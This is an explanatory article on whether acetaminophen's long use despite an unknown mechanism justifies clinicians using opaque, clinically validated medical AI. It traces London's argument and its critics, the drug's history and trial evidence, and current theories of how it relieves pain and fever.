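# Acetaminophen as a precedent for trusting opaque medical AI on clinical evidence

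## What is the argument from acetaminophen, and who makes it?

Acetaminophen is a painkiller and fever reducer sold in North America as Tylenol. Most other countries call it paracetamol, and Panadol is a common brand there. Chemists first synthesised it in the late 1800s, and it has been in mass use for about seventy years. Scientific American reports a trade association's estimate that 52 million people in the United States take a product containing it every week. Yet pharmacologists still dispute its mechanism of action, the chain of biological events by which it produces its effect. According to Tufts University School of Medicine's *how does acetaminophen work*, researchers have proposed several mechanisms and later refuted them, and the most promising explanation is still speculative.

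That gap between use and understanding is why the drug comes up in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Hospitals increasingly use decision-support software, which gives a clinician a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommendation about a patient. Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* described how Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston ran each of its 50,000 yearly screening mammograms through a deep-learning model and passed the result to the radiologist. Programmers train such a model on a large set of images labeled with the right answers, instead of writing rules for reading them. The model is a network of many layers of simple computing units, and training adjusts the connections between the units until the outputs match the labels. The finished model can be very accurate, but people can see only what goes in and what comes out, and can't tell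 from the connections why it gave a particular answer. They therefore call it an opaque system, or a black box.

One remedy is to build an interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, that is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. Another is to keep the black box and use a second method to explain its output afterwards, for example with a heat map over the part of an X-ray that seems to have counted most. This post hoc explanation may not match what the model did. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that anyone who demands an explanation from a medical black box today will get a post hoc one, and they advise against demanding it.

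The acetaminophen argument is that medicine should do without the explanation and rely on clinical validation, which is evidence from use with patients that an intervention improves outcomes for a stated purpose. This evidence usually comes from a randomised controlled trial (RCT), which assigns patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the treatment. Accuracy on stored data alone doesn't count. The Boston hospital's researchers had a second model, which predicted a woman's risk of breast cancer over five years. In a 2019 study of old mammograms from about 40,000 women, it clearly beat the standard method on a test set of about 4,000 of them, but the study didn't show whether women do better when their doctors use the model. When Genin and Grote (2021) surveyed the field in *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, most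 studies had likewise tested models on stored data without showing whether patients benefited. They add that researchers tended to measure surrogate endpoints, such as detection rates, in place of the outcomes patients care about, such as survival.

A model can also score well on stored data despite having faults. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, describe how some models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on the letter "R" that marks the patient's right side. Such a pattern, which predicts the answer in the training data but has no medical bearing on it, is called a shortcut. Another hazard is distribution shift, which occurs when the patients or data a model handles in use differ from those it was developed on. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, give the example of a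 model that diagnoses COVID-19 from cough and loss of smell, and gets worse as the virus mutates and the symptoms change.

### The argument in steps

Most authors compress the reasoning into a sentence or two. Written out, it runs like this:

1. Doctors are right to recommend acetaminophen, although nobody has established how it works.
2. What makes them right is clinical validation: evidence from patients that the drug relieves pain and fever at a tolerable risk.
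3. Researchers can validate an opaque decision-support system in the same way and to the same standard.
4. Medicine should hold everything it uses on patients to the same standard of evidence.
5. Therefore, once an opaque system has passed clinical validation, a clinician is right to use it without an explanation of its outputs.

Almost nobody disputes the first premise. The second is historical, and a sceptic could argue that doctors came to trust acetaminophen through long familiarity, with trials arriving later or mattering less. Whether researchers can validate software as they validate a drug depends on how similar the two are. The demand for equal standards is more a moral premise than a scientific one. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls the whole argument a "consistency argument". The name is apt because critics must explain why software deserves a stricter rule than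 a drug, which they may be able to do.

### Three claims that travel together

Writers who cite acetaminophen, aspirin or lithium often argue for more than one conclusion, and the drugs support some of these conclusions far better than others.

The most modest claim is that justified use does not require a known mechanism. A single sound counterexample establishes this for drugs, and acetaminophen looks like one. Hatherley (2023) concedes the point in *Data over dialogue*, a doctoral thesis that reprints a 2022 article written with Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard. The three philosophers call the comparison with drugs a powerful criticism of anyone who would ban opaque systems outright, but they add that it leaves open whether interpretable systems have advantages that justify preferring them.

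The claim that clinical validation is sufficient is much stronger. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View, on which a clinician is justified in using a black-box device's output if the device has passed the standards that medicine applies to the safety and reliability of drugs and devices. On the rival Explanation View, the clinician must also have a post hoc explanation of why the system produced that output. No single drug can prove the Validation View. The use of acetaminophen, for example, might be justified partly by its familiar dose range or by an effect that patients can feel within hours, as well as by the clinical evidence. Holm accepts that validation will sometimes be enough, but denies that it is enough where clinician and patient are supposed to decide together, since the patient may reasonably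 ask why the system ranks one treatment above another.

Another argument is that preferring explainable but less accurate systems harms patients. This is true only if interpretable models are less accurate, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes, and if the extra accuracy of opaque models improves patients' health. The history of painkillers has little bearing on this argument, and Hatherley and his co-authors are right to treat it separately from the one about drugs. Someone could accept everything about acetaminophen and still choose the interpretable model, if it did nearly as well and doctors used it better.

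### London's version

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, published the best-known statement of the argument in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, in early 2019. His examples are aspirin and lithium, and he doesn't mention acetaminophen. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. Psychiatrists have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and how it works remains uncertain.

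London argues against a view that the computer scientist William Swartout set out in 1983. Swartout wrote that a doctor who consults an expert can ask whether the expert considered some factor, and expects an answer based on sound medical principles. He thought a program that gives advice must be able to give such answers too. London traces this expectation to the Greek idea of *techne*, a productive skill that comes with a theory of why its methods succeed. In Aristotle's example, an "empiric" knows from experience that chicken is good for people but can't say why. A theorist knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean. Someone who has the science of medicine knows both, and prescribes chicken because it is a lean meat and lean meat causes health. But Aristotle also remarked that the empiric often gets better results than the person who has only the theory, and London builds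 on that remark.

London's modern example of a techne is structural engineering. An engineer designing a bridge knows which features of the site and materials matter, can quantify them, and can simulate the loads to within a practical margin of error. She can therefore explain her choices to the people who will pay for the bridge or drive across it, and they can hold her to account. Deep learning looks poor by that standard. London calls it atheoretic, associationist and opaque. Its designers don't build in a causal model, and the regularities the trained network captures need not be causal. He cites a system that associated a negative cocaine test in a patient's record with a higher chance of readmission to hospital, which doesn't help a doctor keep the patient out of hospital.

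London answers that most of medicine would fail the engineer's test too. The engineer can explain because she knows nearly all of the relevant causes, whereas medical knowledge of causes is, in his phrase, "in its infancy". Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use, and half of those that reach phase III, the large late trials, fail there, which reflects poorly on the theories behind them. Some plausible theories have led doctors to use harmful treatments, such as radical mastectomy. Clinicians' own judgement is also hard to inspect. When a doctor decides whether a trial result holds for a patient older or sicker than those in the trial, she draws on associations she may be unable to explain, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. Medicine is therefore often atheoretic, associationist and opaque itself, and doctors manage this by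 testing treatments. Ratti and Zuchowski restate the parallel, arguing that drugs and machine-learning systems share these three properties and that trials manage the resulting risks without removing any of them.

He is also unsure what people want when they ask for interpretability. If they want a plausible explanation after the fact, humans and machines can both supply one, but it may have little to do with how either reached the decision. If they want to step through every calculation, deep learning fails that test, but so do most human decisions. Critics often warn of a pneumonia model that ranked asthma patients as low-risk, which he takes as a reason to confine a model to questions its data can answer.

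In the essay, London is harshest about giving up accuracy to get a model that people can follow. A less accurate diagnostic test misses disease in some patients and sends others for tests they don't need. Unless there is concrete assurance of benefits that make up for this, London writes, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". The criticism doesn't apply to someone who can show that patients gain more from an interpretable model because doctors understand it and act on it sensibly. Hatherley and his co-authors think this will sometimes happen, and they reuse London's phrase to say that a blanket preference for accuracy may also be a lethal prejudice.

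London attaches many conditions to the use of black boxes. He wants regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks for which researchers have validated it, much as a drug has approved indications, and to discourage likely uses that nobody has tested. Developers should test the system on several data sets that reflect the variety of real clinics, to find the circumstances in which it becomes inaccurate. Before deployment, he wants prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time instead of going back over old records, to compare the system with standard care on clinically important endpoints. If people also perform the software's task, researchers should measure their performance too. After deployment, somebody has to keep auditing the system and reassess its accuracy as clinical practice changes. London and the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman had earlier used the term "intervention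 ensemble" for a drug together with the indication, dose, users and monitoring under which researchers have shown it to help. London is in effect asking for the same package for software. The Boston risk model would have met very few of these conditions on the basis of its 2019 result.

### From smallpox vaccine to acetaminophen

Scherer (2017) made the comparison before London did, in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*. He pointed to the smallpox vaccine, which Edward Jenner developed in the 1790s, about a century before anyone discovered viruses, and to tricyclic antidepressants, whose mechanism is still hypothetical. He argued that society tolerates such drugs because they are tested before sale. He concluded that an AI system that cannot "show its work" should be rigorously tested before it reaches the public, though he doubted that any government would build a regime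 as heavy as the one for drugs.

Eric Topol, who directs the Scripps Research Translational Institute, wrote in his 2019 book *Deep Medicine* that "we already accept black boxes in medicine", in a passage that Hatherley quotes. He gave the example of electroconvulsive therapy, which is highly effective against severe depression although no one can explain why, and added that many drugs are like that. Topol also told Undark that if prospective trials validated AI models, there would be every reason to bring them into the clinic, even if doctors had no idea why they worked. In the same article, Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School accepted doctors using AI programs "in black box fashion like the rest of medicine", so long as someone tracked the programs' false positives and false negatives over time.

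The acetaminophen version that Hatherley quotes comes from Wang, Kaushal and Khullar (2020), in *Should health care demand interpretable artificial intelligence or accept "black box" medicine?*, a short article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that went online in December 2019. Wang, Kaushal and Khullar write that acetaminophen and penicillin "were in widespread use for decades before their mechanism of action was understood". This is slightly inaccurate, because scientists have worked out how penicillin kills bacteria but still don't fully understand how acetaminophen works. If anything, the error makes the example seem weaker than it is. Aspirin and penicillin show that doctors can reasonably use a drug before anyone can explain how it works, while acetaminophen and lithium show that doctors keep using drugs that still lack a full explanation.

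In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, said that doctors routinely prescribe some 4,900 drugs and "we don't fully know how most of them really work". Doctors use them, he said, because randomised trials have shown a benefit. For AI models, he said, "Judicious testing should be enough." This states the sufficiency claim almost directly, although Shah restricts it to tools that help clinicians. He thinks the law should require a causal explanation when software automatically denies people a loan, bail or a place in a health care programme.

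Abgrall and colleagues, writing for critical-care doctors, argue both for and against requiring explanations from medical AI. Their case against mentions acetaminophen in a single sentence, alongside laboratory tests and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), as something clinicians use without fully understanding how it works. MRI is a poor comparison for acetaminophen because physicists understand the scanner very well, even if the doctor doesn't, whereas nobody has a settled account of how the drug works. Hatherley, following the researcher Jenna Burrell, distinguishes a user's lack of technical training from complexity that defeats human reasoning altogether, and the worry about deep learning mainly concerns the second. The MRI example shows that doctors can rely on other people's knowledge, which few critics of black boxes would deny.

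Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, quote a version of the argument that extends "From acetaminophen to metformin" (a diabetes drug) and through antidepressants to gastric bypass surgery. *The Latent Space Hypothesis* (2025) adds general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation, but warns that AI complicates simple historical analogies. Some people who build and use medical AI reason in a similar way. A member of the team behind Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning tool for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, remarked that "the human body is a black box", which gave *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) its title. One intensive-care doctor in the 24-country interview study *Building a house without foundations?* was comfortable with an unexplained system given evidence that it works. Another expected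 people to be unhappy only once the system stopped working or was used for cases its makers hadn't intended, which is close to London's point about validated tasks.

Opponents take the comparison seriously. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which advises physicians to avoid straightforward uses of black-box AI, calls it the best objection to its own case. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, accept it as far as medical outcomes go, but reply that medicine also involves relations between persons, and that the workings of a black box arguably can't count as reasons because nobody can follow or evaluate them. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed thirty-four publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus, nor any movement towards one over six years. London was the leading figure among those who thought explainability unnecessary,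 while the philosopher Luciano Floridi, on the other side, wanted it added to the four standard principles of biomedical ethics. In 2026, Ratti and Zuchowski judged that the parallel with drugs was still only "a fascinating suggestion", and began to work out what it would require of software developers.

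## Was acetaminophen proven in trials before it was trusted?

The acetaminophen argument depends on the claim that doctors are right to recommend the drug because testing in patients has shown that it works. This is true for some uses, but families had relied on acetaminophen for decades before researchers ran large placebo-controlled trials of several common uses, and some of those trials did not show a benefit.

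### From the laboratory to phenacetin

Harmon Northrop Morse, a chemist at Johns Hopkins University, made acetaminophen in 1878. He described its crystals and measured their melting point but did not study its medical effects, according to *Paracetamol or Acetaminophen?*, a history on LITFL, a website run by emergency doctors.

Doctors gave patients acetanilide, a chemical relative of acetaminophen, before they used acetaminophen itself. In 1886 Arnold Cahn and Paul Hepp, who worked at a clinic in Strasbourg, reported that acetanilide lowered fever in animals and in 24 patients. They wrote only that "a fortunate accident" had put the substance in their hands. In the popular story, a patient with worms received acetanilide by mistake instead of naphthalene, and his fever fell while the worms survived. *Acetaminophen and pregnancy* repeats this story and dates the mistake to 1884, and Brune,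 Renner and Tiegs (2015), in *Acetaminophen/paracetamol*, also begin the drug's history with a mistake involving worms. LITFL concludes that later writers added the details, which seems the safer reading.

Some of Cahn and Hepp's patients turned blue because acetanilide was changing part of their haemoglobin into methaemoglobin, which can't carry oxygen. The two doctors felt uneasy about the blue colour at first, then dismissed it. The chemist Otto Hinsberg and the pharmacologist Alfred Kast looked for a safer related drug and arrived at phenacetin, which manufacturers could make cheaply from a by-product of the German dye industry.

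The German physician Joseph von Mering also tested acetaminophen, publishing his results in 1893. It reduced fever and eased nerve pain promptly, but he thought it damaged the blood much as related drugs did, and he preferred phenacetin. He was wrong about the blood, but doctors ignored acetaminophen for the next half-century. In 1899 researchers found that the body turns acetanilide into acetaminophen, but nobody followed up the result (Freo, Ruocco and colleagues, 2021, *Paracetamol: A Review of Guideline Recommendations*). Von Mering had reached his mistaken conclusion by giving patients the drugs and observing the effects, long before the first modern randomised trial.

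### A revival that rested on metabolism

The correction came from biochemical research funded by the makers of rival headache remedies. Robert McNeil, whose family firm later developed Tylenol, described this in *Robert L. McNeil, Jr.*, an oral history recorded in 2001 and 2002. He recalled that companies selling acetanilide and similar products set up an institute to fund outside research because they thought people would distrust studies from their own laboratories. The companies hoped the results would support the safety of their products, but some of the results were evidence against it.

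David Lester and Leon Greenberg reported in 1947 that acetaminophen was a major breakdown product of acetanilide in human blood. They gave rats large doses of acetaminophen and saw no methaemoglobinaemia, the condition that had turned Cahn and Hepp's patients blue. Bernard Brodie and Julius Axelrod confirmed in 1948 that acetaminophen was the main breakdown product of acetanilide in people. With Frederick Flinn, they also found that it relieved pain as well as acetanilide did, and they attributed the blood damage to a different breakdown product. In 1949, Brodie and Axelrod showed that the body also converts phenacetin into acetaminophen. They suggested that manufacturers replace acetanilide with acetaminophen.

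The case for switching to acetaminophen was an inference. Patients had been taking acetanilide and phenacetin for some sixty years, and their bodies had been turning much of each dose into acetaminophen, which probably accounted for much of their relief. The damage to the blood came from other breakdown products of the older drugs, so acetaminophen taken by itself should give the relief without the damage. *Paracetamol, phenacetin and aspirin*, an article in the *Drug and Therapeutics Bulletin*, describes manufacturers offering acetaminophen as having the therapeutic but not the toxic effects of the older drugs.

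The metabolic research of the 1940s showed what the body does to acetaminophen but didn't reveal the drug's mechanism of action. Defenders of opaque AI are right that doctors adopted the drug without that knowledge. But its adoption didn't rest on clinical results alone, because manufacturers chose the molecule, and expected it to be safer than phenacetin, based on a biochemical explanation. That explanation was correct about the blood but barely covered other organs. Brune and his co-authors call the belief that acetaminophen is safer than phenacetin a "false assumption", since the body also turns some acetaminophen into a compound that can destroy the liver.

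### What the makers knew at launch

Histories give both 1950 and 1955 as the year acetaminophen went on sale in the United States because they count different products. In 1950 the drug company Squibb introduced Trigesic, a combination of acetaminophen and other ingredients. Squibb soon withdrew it after a few users developed agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells. McNeil remembered two deaths, while other accounts mention three cases. Speakers at a symposium in May 1951 concluded that acetaminophen hadn't caused the disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Tylenol Elixir, a liquid for children with acetaminophen as its only painkiller, in April 1955, and McNeil Laboratories began selling it in May. Panadol reached Britain in 1956.

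McNeil's sales staff had doubted that the firm could compete with aspirin, which was cheaper and had been on sale for decades. He proposed a prescription liquid for paediatricians, partly because the company already knew how to make palatable liquid medicines. In 1955 US law required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe, but they did not have to show that it worked until Congress added that requirement in 1962.

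The firm tested the elixir for toxicity and then asked two Philadelphia paediatricians, Joseph Ritter and Donald Cornely, to try it on sick children. Their main paper covered about 121 children, all of whom received the drug. McNeil agreed with an interviewer that the study seemed to have no control group. The paper came out in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in April 1956, eleven months after the elixir went on sale.

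McNeil recalled that the paediatricians were impressed by the "dramatic reduction in fever". A child's fever goes up and down by itself, and adults tend to give medicine when it is high, so many of these temperatures would have fallen anyway. Without an untreated group, nobody could tell how much of the fall was due to the drug. McNeil argued in his defence that the quality of observation matters more than the number of patients, and that his company's physicians had often been at the bedside. He also said that even the 5,000 patients expected of a modern drug programme are too few to reveal some side effects, which appear only after a million people have taken the drug. That is a fair point about rare harms, but it doesn't make up for the lack of an untreated group.

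Batterman and Grossman published a two-page report on the drug's pain relief and safety in March 1955. In 1956, the *British Medical Journal* published Newton and Tanner's *N-acetyl-para-aminophenol as an analgesic*, which reported a controlled trial. The trial used sequential analysis, in which researchers check the results as they accumulate and stop once the answer is clear enough. Controlled testing of acetaminophen as a painkiller was therefore under way at about the time the drug went on sale, but these early studies couldn't justify the much wider range of uses that doctors later found for it.

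### How it stayed on the market

Acetaminophen became popular partly because its predecessors failed. By the 1950s, when phenacetin had been on sale for more than half a century, doctors were linking its long-term use to kidney disease. They later linked it to cancers of the urinary tract. Nicolas, Leoni and colleagues (2026), in *Paracetamol*, a history of the drug's changing reputation, argue that these problems helped acetaminophen more than enthusiasm for the drug itself did. By the 1970s and 1980s, acetaminophen had largely replaced phenacetin. Doctors also liked that it didn't cause stomach ulcers, as aspirin and its relatives could, or dependence, as opioids could. Nicolas and colleagues say that its reputation for safety came mostly from comparison with the alternatives, but that people came to treat it as a fact about the drug alone.

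In the United States, acetaminophen moved from prescription to over-the-counter sale around 1960. McNeil dated the change to a 1961 application for a tablet, but its successor, McNeil Consumer Healthcare (1999), told the FDA that the children's forms had been sold over the counter since 1959. Either way, the drug was available without a prescription before Congress passed the 1962 law.

The FDA then reviewed the many over-the-counter medicines already on sale, grouping them by active ingredient and using expert panels. According to FDA's *Rulemaking History for OTC Internal Analgesic Drug Products*, the agency published the painkiller panel's report in July 1977 and a proposed rule, the "tentative final monograph", in November 1988. A monograph lists the ingredients, doses and labels that the agency accepts as "generally recognized as safe and effective", and a company that follows it doesn't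 need separate approval for its product. The painkiller monograph remained tentative until Congress changed the system in 2020, and acetaminophen stayed on sale throughout.

Acetaminophen was already widely used by the time the panel reported. Ameer (1977), in *Acetaminophen*, counted more than 200 formulations containing it, objected that companies "forcefully promoted" it as a safe substitute for aspirin, and called for a re-evaluation. Evidence on the right dose was still arriving much later, after millions of people had been taking 1,000 mg for years. The Tan Sheet's *Glaxo Acetaminophen Efficacy Studies Fill FDA's 1,000-MG Dose Data Gaps* reported that GlaxoSmithKline, which wanted the FDA to keep that dose on open sale, had produced data showing that it relieved pain better than 500 or 650 mg.

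### Pain and fever that pass quickly

The evidence is best for short-lived pain. Reviewers often express it as the number needed to treat, which is how many people must take the drug for one more to get a given result than would have on placebo. A lower number means the drug works better. If 50 in 100 people improve on the drug and 25 in 100 improve on placebo, the number needed to treat is four.

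| Use | Result counted | On acetaminophen | On placebo | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain after surgery | At least half the pain relieved over four to six hours | about 50% | about 20% | about 4 |
| Migraine | Relief within one hour | 39% | 20% | about 5 |
| Tension headache | No pain after two hours | 21% | 18% | about 33 |

The surgical figures come from a 2008 review by Toms and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence. They pooled 51 single-dose trials with more than 5,700 patients. The surgical result is good for a drug that costs pennies, although ibuprofen works better after wisdom teeth are removed. The tension-headache figure looks poor partly because it counts only people whose pain had gone completely. A later Cochrane review put the number needed to treat for the same result at 22, which is still high. Acetaminophen also doesn't relieve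 the pain newborn babies feel during medical procedures, so even "short-lived pain" is too broad a description of its use.

Acetaminophen has a real but small effect on fever. A standard dose lowers a child's temperature by about 0.2 °C, and higher doses may lower it by as much as 0.7 °C. In critically ill patients, it lowers temperature by 0.2 to 0.3 °C more than control treatments do, but makes no difference to how many die. It doesn't prevent the seizures that some children have with a fever. Temperature is a surrogate endpoint here. Parents usually want the child to feel better, and a doctor may want to prevent complications, but a lower temperature guarantees neither. Nicolas and colleagues write that robust evidence supports the drug for short-term treatment of fever. That claim is sound for temperature but much weaker for the course of the illness.

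### Back pain and osteoarthritis

Doctors had long recommended acetaminophen as the first drug to try for back pain or osteoarthritis by the time large trials tested it in these patients. According to Nicolas and colleagues, doctors often based this recommendation on clinical experience and on the drug's effectiveness for other kinds of acute pain.

The most important trial was PACE, which Williams and colleagues ran in Australia and published in the *Lancet* in 2014. They randomly assigned 1,652 people with a new episode of low back pain to one of three groups for up to four weeks. In the first group, 550 people took acetaminophen regularly, at just under four grams a day. In the second, 549 took it as needed, up to the same daily limit, and in the third, 553 took a placebo. Neither patients nor researchers knew who had the real drug, and everyone received advice and reassurance. The median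 time to recovery was 17 days in both acetaminophen groups and 16 days in the placebo group. The drug also did not improve pain, disability, sleep or quality of life.

Half of the patients recovered within about two and a half weeks whatever they took, which may also help explain why doctors had believed in the treatment for so long. A doctor who prescribed acetaminophen for back pain would have seen most patients get better and had little reason to doubt the drug, just as the Philadelphia paediatricians had little reason to doubt the elixir.

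In a 2015 *BMJ* review, Machado and colleagues pooled the placebo-controlled trials of acetaminophen for back pain and osteoarthritis. On a scale from 0 to 100, acetaminophen reduced back pain by about half a point more than placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. In hip or knee osteoarthritis the benefit was just under four points, which was statistically significant but well short of the nine or so points that the reviewers considered large enough to matter to a patient. PACE supplied most of the back-pain patients, so the half-point figure largely repeats its result. The osteoarthritis result comes from separate trials, so it adds more to the evidence from PACE.

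The evidence against the drug also has gaps. Nicolas and colleagues discuss PACE in a section on chronic pain, but its patients had acute pain. Reviewers have found no randomised trials of acetaminophen for chronic back pain or for pain that runs down the leg from a nerve in the spine, so for those conditions the drug is untested more than disproved. The osteoarthritis trials were mostly short, and an average can hide a minority of patients who benefit. Nicolas and colleagues accept that some subgroups might do better with adequate doses. Their paper is a narrative review that didn't formally grade the quality of the studies, and at one point they say there is ample evidence of benefit in chronic pain, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. For acute low back pain, though, a trial as large and careful as PACE makes a worthwhile effect unlikely.

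### Guidelines changed faster than habits

Several medical bodies revised their advice. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommended acetaminophen as the first drug to try for low back pain in 2009, but now advises against relying on it. According to Nicolas and colleagues, the American College of Rheumatology preferred it as a first option for osteoarthritis in 2012, then gave it only a conditional recommendation in 2019. In the 2019 guideline, the College says the drug probably does nothing for most people with osteoarthritis, and suggests short, occasional use for those who can't take anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. European rheumatologists recommended trying acetaminophen first for knee osteoarthritis in 2003, but have since moved to more restricted, individual use.

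Prescribing changed much less. Nicolas and colleagues report that acetaminophen is still among the drugs doctors most often prescribe first for back pain and osteoarthritis. They cite studies of continuing use, not sales figures from before and after 2014, so the size of any decline is unclear. They attribute the persistence partly to habit. Negative results spread slowly, and a disappointing trial isn't enough by itself to make doctors give up a familiar treatment. Doctors had also learned to prescribe the drug from years of favourable guidelines.

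Some of this behaviour is defensible. A doctor treating an elderly patient with a history of stomach bleeding may reasonably avoid ibuprofen, and may be even more reluctant to prescribe an opioid. Acetaminophen is cheap, and a short course at the recommended dose is safe for most people. But being safer than the alternatives is a reason to choose a treatment only if it works. If it does no better than placebo, the patient would do as well with advice and time, and would avoid even a small risk.

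### The premise after the trials

Whether acetaminophen is "validated by clinical testing" depends on the use and the year. A doctor who recommends it today after a tooth extraction can point to dozens of controlled trials. A paediatrician who prescribed the elixir in the summer of 1955 had an unpublished study without a control group, an argument from metabolism and long experience with two related drugs. Someone who prescribed it for acute back pain in 2005 was following official advice that a good trial would later contradict. Clinical testing had validated only the first of these uses, though all three doctors probably felt equally sure of the drug.

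Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that trials exposed the failures, and that the researchers who ran them didn't need to know how acetaminophen works. PACE would have produced the same answer however well the drug's mechanism was understood. A persuasive theory might even have delayed the discovery by encouraging doctors to assume that a drug that eases toothache must also ease backache. Nicolas and colleagues do suggest lowering expectations for inflamed joints, because the drug is now thought to act mainly in the brain and spinal cord and to do little against inflammation. But this is largely hindsight, and the guideline committees changed their recommendations because of the trials.

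The reply defends clinical testing as a method, but it weakens acetaminophen as an example of it. The trials could correct medical opinion only after someone ran them, and PACE appeared 59 years after Tylenol went on sale. Nicolas and colleagues conclude that medicine should schedule new tests of treatments that came into use before modern standards of evidence, however familiar they are. London's conditions for medical software include prospective trials before deployment and approval only for the tasks tested. A hospital that installed an opaque system because it seemed to help, and left the controlled trial for later, would be following acetaminophen's history much more closely.

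## What is known about how acetaminophen relieves pain and fever?

Pharmacologists can explain fairly well how acetaminophen lowers a fever. They have about half a dozen explanations for how it relieves pain, based mostly on experiments in rats and mice, and some of these explanations contradict each other.

### Fever and the prostaglandin account

During an infection the brain makes more prostaglandin E2, a signalling molecule that acts on the brain's temperature centre and raises body temperature. The body makes prostaglandins from arachidonic acid, a fatty acid, using enzymes called cyclooxygenases, or COX. In the early 1970s the pharmacologists Roderick Flower and John Vane proposed that acetaminophen reduces prostaglandin production in the brain. With less prostaglandin there, the temperature falls back towards normal. Lanteri-Minet and Pegahi (2025), in *Paracetamol and Caffeine Combination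 in Pain Management*, accept this explanation for fever but say that the drug's action on pain is still under investigation. The explanation for fever is not fully settled either. *Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) and the Developing Brain*, a 2021 review, describes a further proposal that other receptors in the brain also help lower body temperature.

Pain is harder to explain this way. Aspirin and ibuprofen block COX in injured tissue, so they reduce swelling as well as pain. Acetaminophen barely reduces swelling, which suggests that it has little effect on COX outside the brain. A form of COX found mainly in the brain and especially sensitive to acetaminophen would explain this, and in 2002 researchers working with dog tissue proposed one, which they called COX-3. But the human version of the gene doesn't appear to produce a working enzyme of this kind, and Nicolas and colleagues describe the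 hypothesis as unsupported in humans.

The failure of the COX-3 hypothesis didn't rule out the wider prostaglandin account, because acetaminophen might still inhibit the ordinary COX enzymes in the brain. By then, other researchers had begun to study what the body turns the drug into.

### The route through AM404

The liver removes a small chemical group from some of the acetaminophen, leaving p-aminophenol. According to the 2020 review *Analgesic Effect of Acetaminophen*, p-aminophenol passes easily from the blood into the brain. There the enzyme FAAH joins it to arachidonic acid to form a compound called AM404.

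AM404 could relieve pain in two ways. It activates TRPV1, the receptor that responds to heat and to the hot ingredient in chillies. Activating TRPV1 in the skin hurts, but activating it in parts of the brain suppresses pain. AM404 also seems to slow the removal of anandamide, one of the body's own cannabis-like molecules (endocannabinoids). The extra anandamide would increase activity at CB1, the main cannabis receptor in the brain.

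Researchers test such a chain by removing one link and checking whether the drug still works. Mice bred without FAAH, and so unable to make AM404 in this way, got no pain relief from acetaminophen. In several experiments, mice bred without CB1 got none either. *TRPV1 in Brain Is Involved in Acetaminophen-Induced Antinociception* (Mallet, Barrière and colleagues, 2010) found that pain relief in rodents also depended on TRPV1 in the brain, and that it occurred without any fall in brain prostaglandins. This is hard to explain if the drug works by lowering prostaglandins. An injected high dose, however, did lower prostaglandins, and it relieved pain even without TRPV1. Acetaminophen may therefore work in more than one way, depending on the dose.

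Some results don't fit the cannabinoid explanation. The 2011 review *Cannabinoid system and cyclooxygenases inhibitors* lists an experiment in which mice received an irritant that makes them writhe, and acetaminophen still relieved their pain after researchers had blocked both known types of cannabis receptor. According to the 2014 review *Care and Feeding of the Endocannabinoid System*, no one knows why a drug that boosts endocannabinoids in rodents has no cannabis-like effects in people. Researchers have detected AM404 in spinal fluid after a dose of acetaminophen, but the amount may be too small to relieve pain.

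Another proposal is that acetaminophen acts through nerve fibres that run from the brainstem to the spinal cord, where they release serotonin and dampen pain signals travelling to the brain. Lanteri-Minet and Pegahi cite experiments on acute pain in which blocking serotonin receptors abolished acetaminophen's effect. This mechanism may be a later stage of the AM404 route rather than an alternative to it, since one of the brain areas where TRPV1 suppresses pain also helps control these fibres.

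*An Improved Model of Heat-Induced Hyperalgesia*, a 2014 study of repeated heat pain, suggests that acetaminophen acts in the brain or spinal cord. The drug did little for the immediate pain of heat or pressure, but it strongly reduced the extra sensitivity that develops when the spinal cord and brain begin to amplify pain signals. The result can't identify the molecule the drug acts on.

### A local anaesthetic made from acetaminophen?

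In June 2025, Maatuf, Kushnir and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem challenged the view that AM404 works mainly in the brain. In *The analgesic paracetamol metabolite AM404 acts peripherally to directly inhibit sodium channels*, they reported that the sensory neurons that carry pain signals from the body can make AM404 themselves. A neuron fires when sodium channels in its membrane open and let charged sodium particles in. The researchers applied AM404 to sensory neurons from newborn rats and found that it blocked two of these channels, NaV1.7 and NaV1.8, at the site where local anaesthetics bind, and that the neurons stopped firing. Other breakdown products of acetaminophen didn't block the channels.

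NaV1.7 is a plausible target for a painkiller. According to *Chronic Pain*, a 2026 review, people born without a working version of it can't feel pain.

The group then injected AM404 into rats' paws. According to Live Science's *We may finally know how Tylenol works*, the treated paw became less sensitive to heat and pressure, most strongly after about an hour, while the other paw didn't change. This is good evidence that AM404 can numb a paw, but weaker evidence about how a tablet works, because a person who swallows acetaminophen might make far less AM404 in the nerves than the researchers injected. Maatuf and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drug relieves pain mainly through these channels. Nial Wheate, a pharmaceutical chemist who wasn't involved, told Live Science that the findings may not apply to humans.

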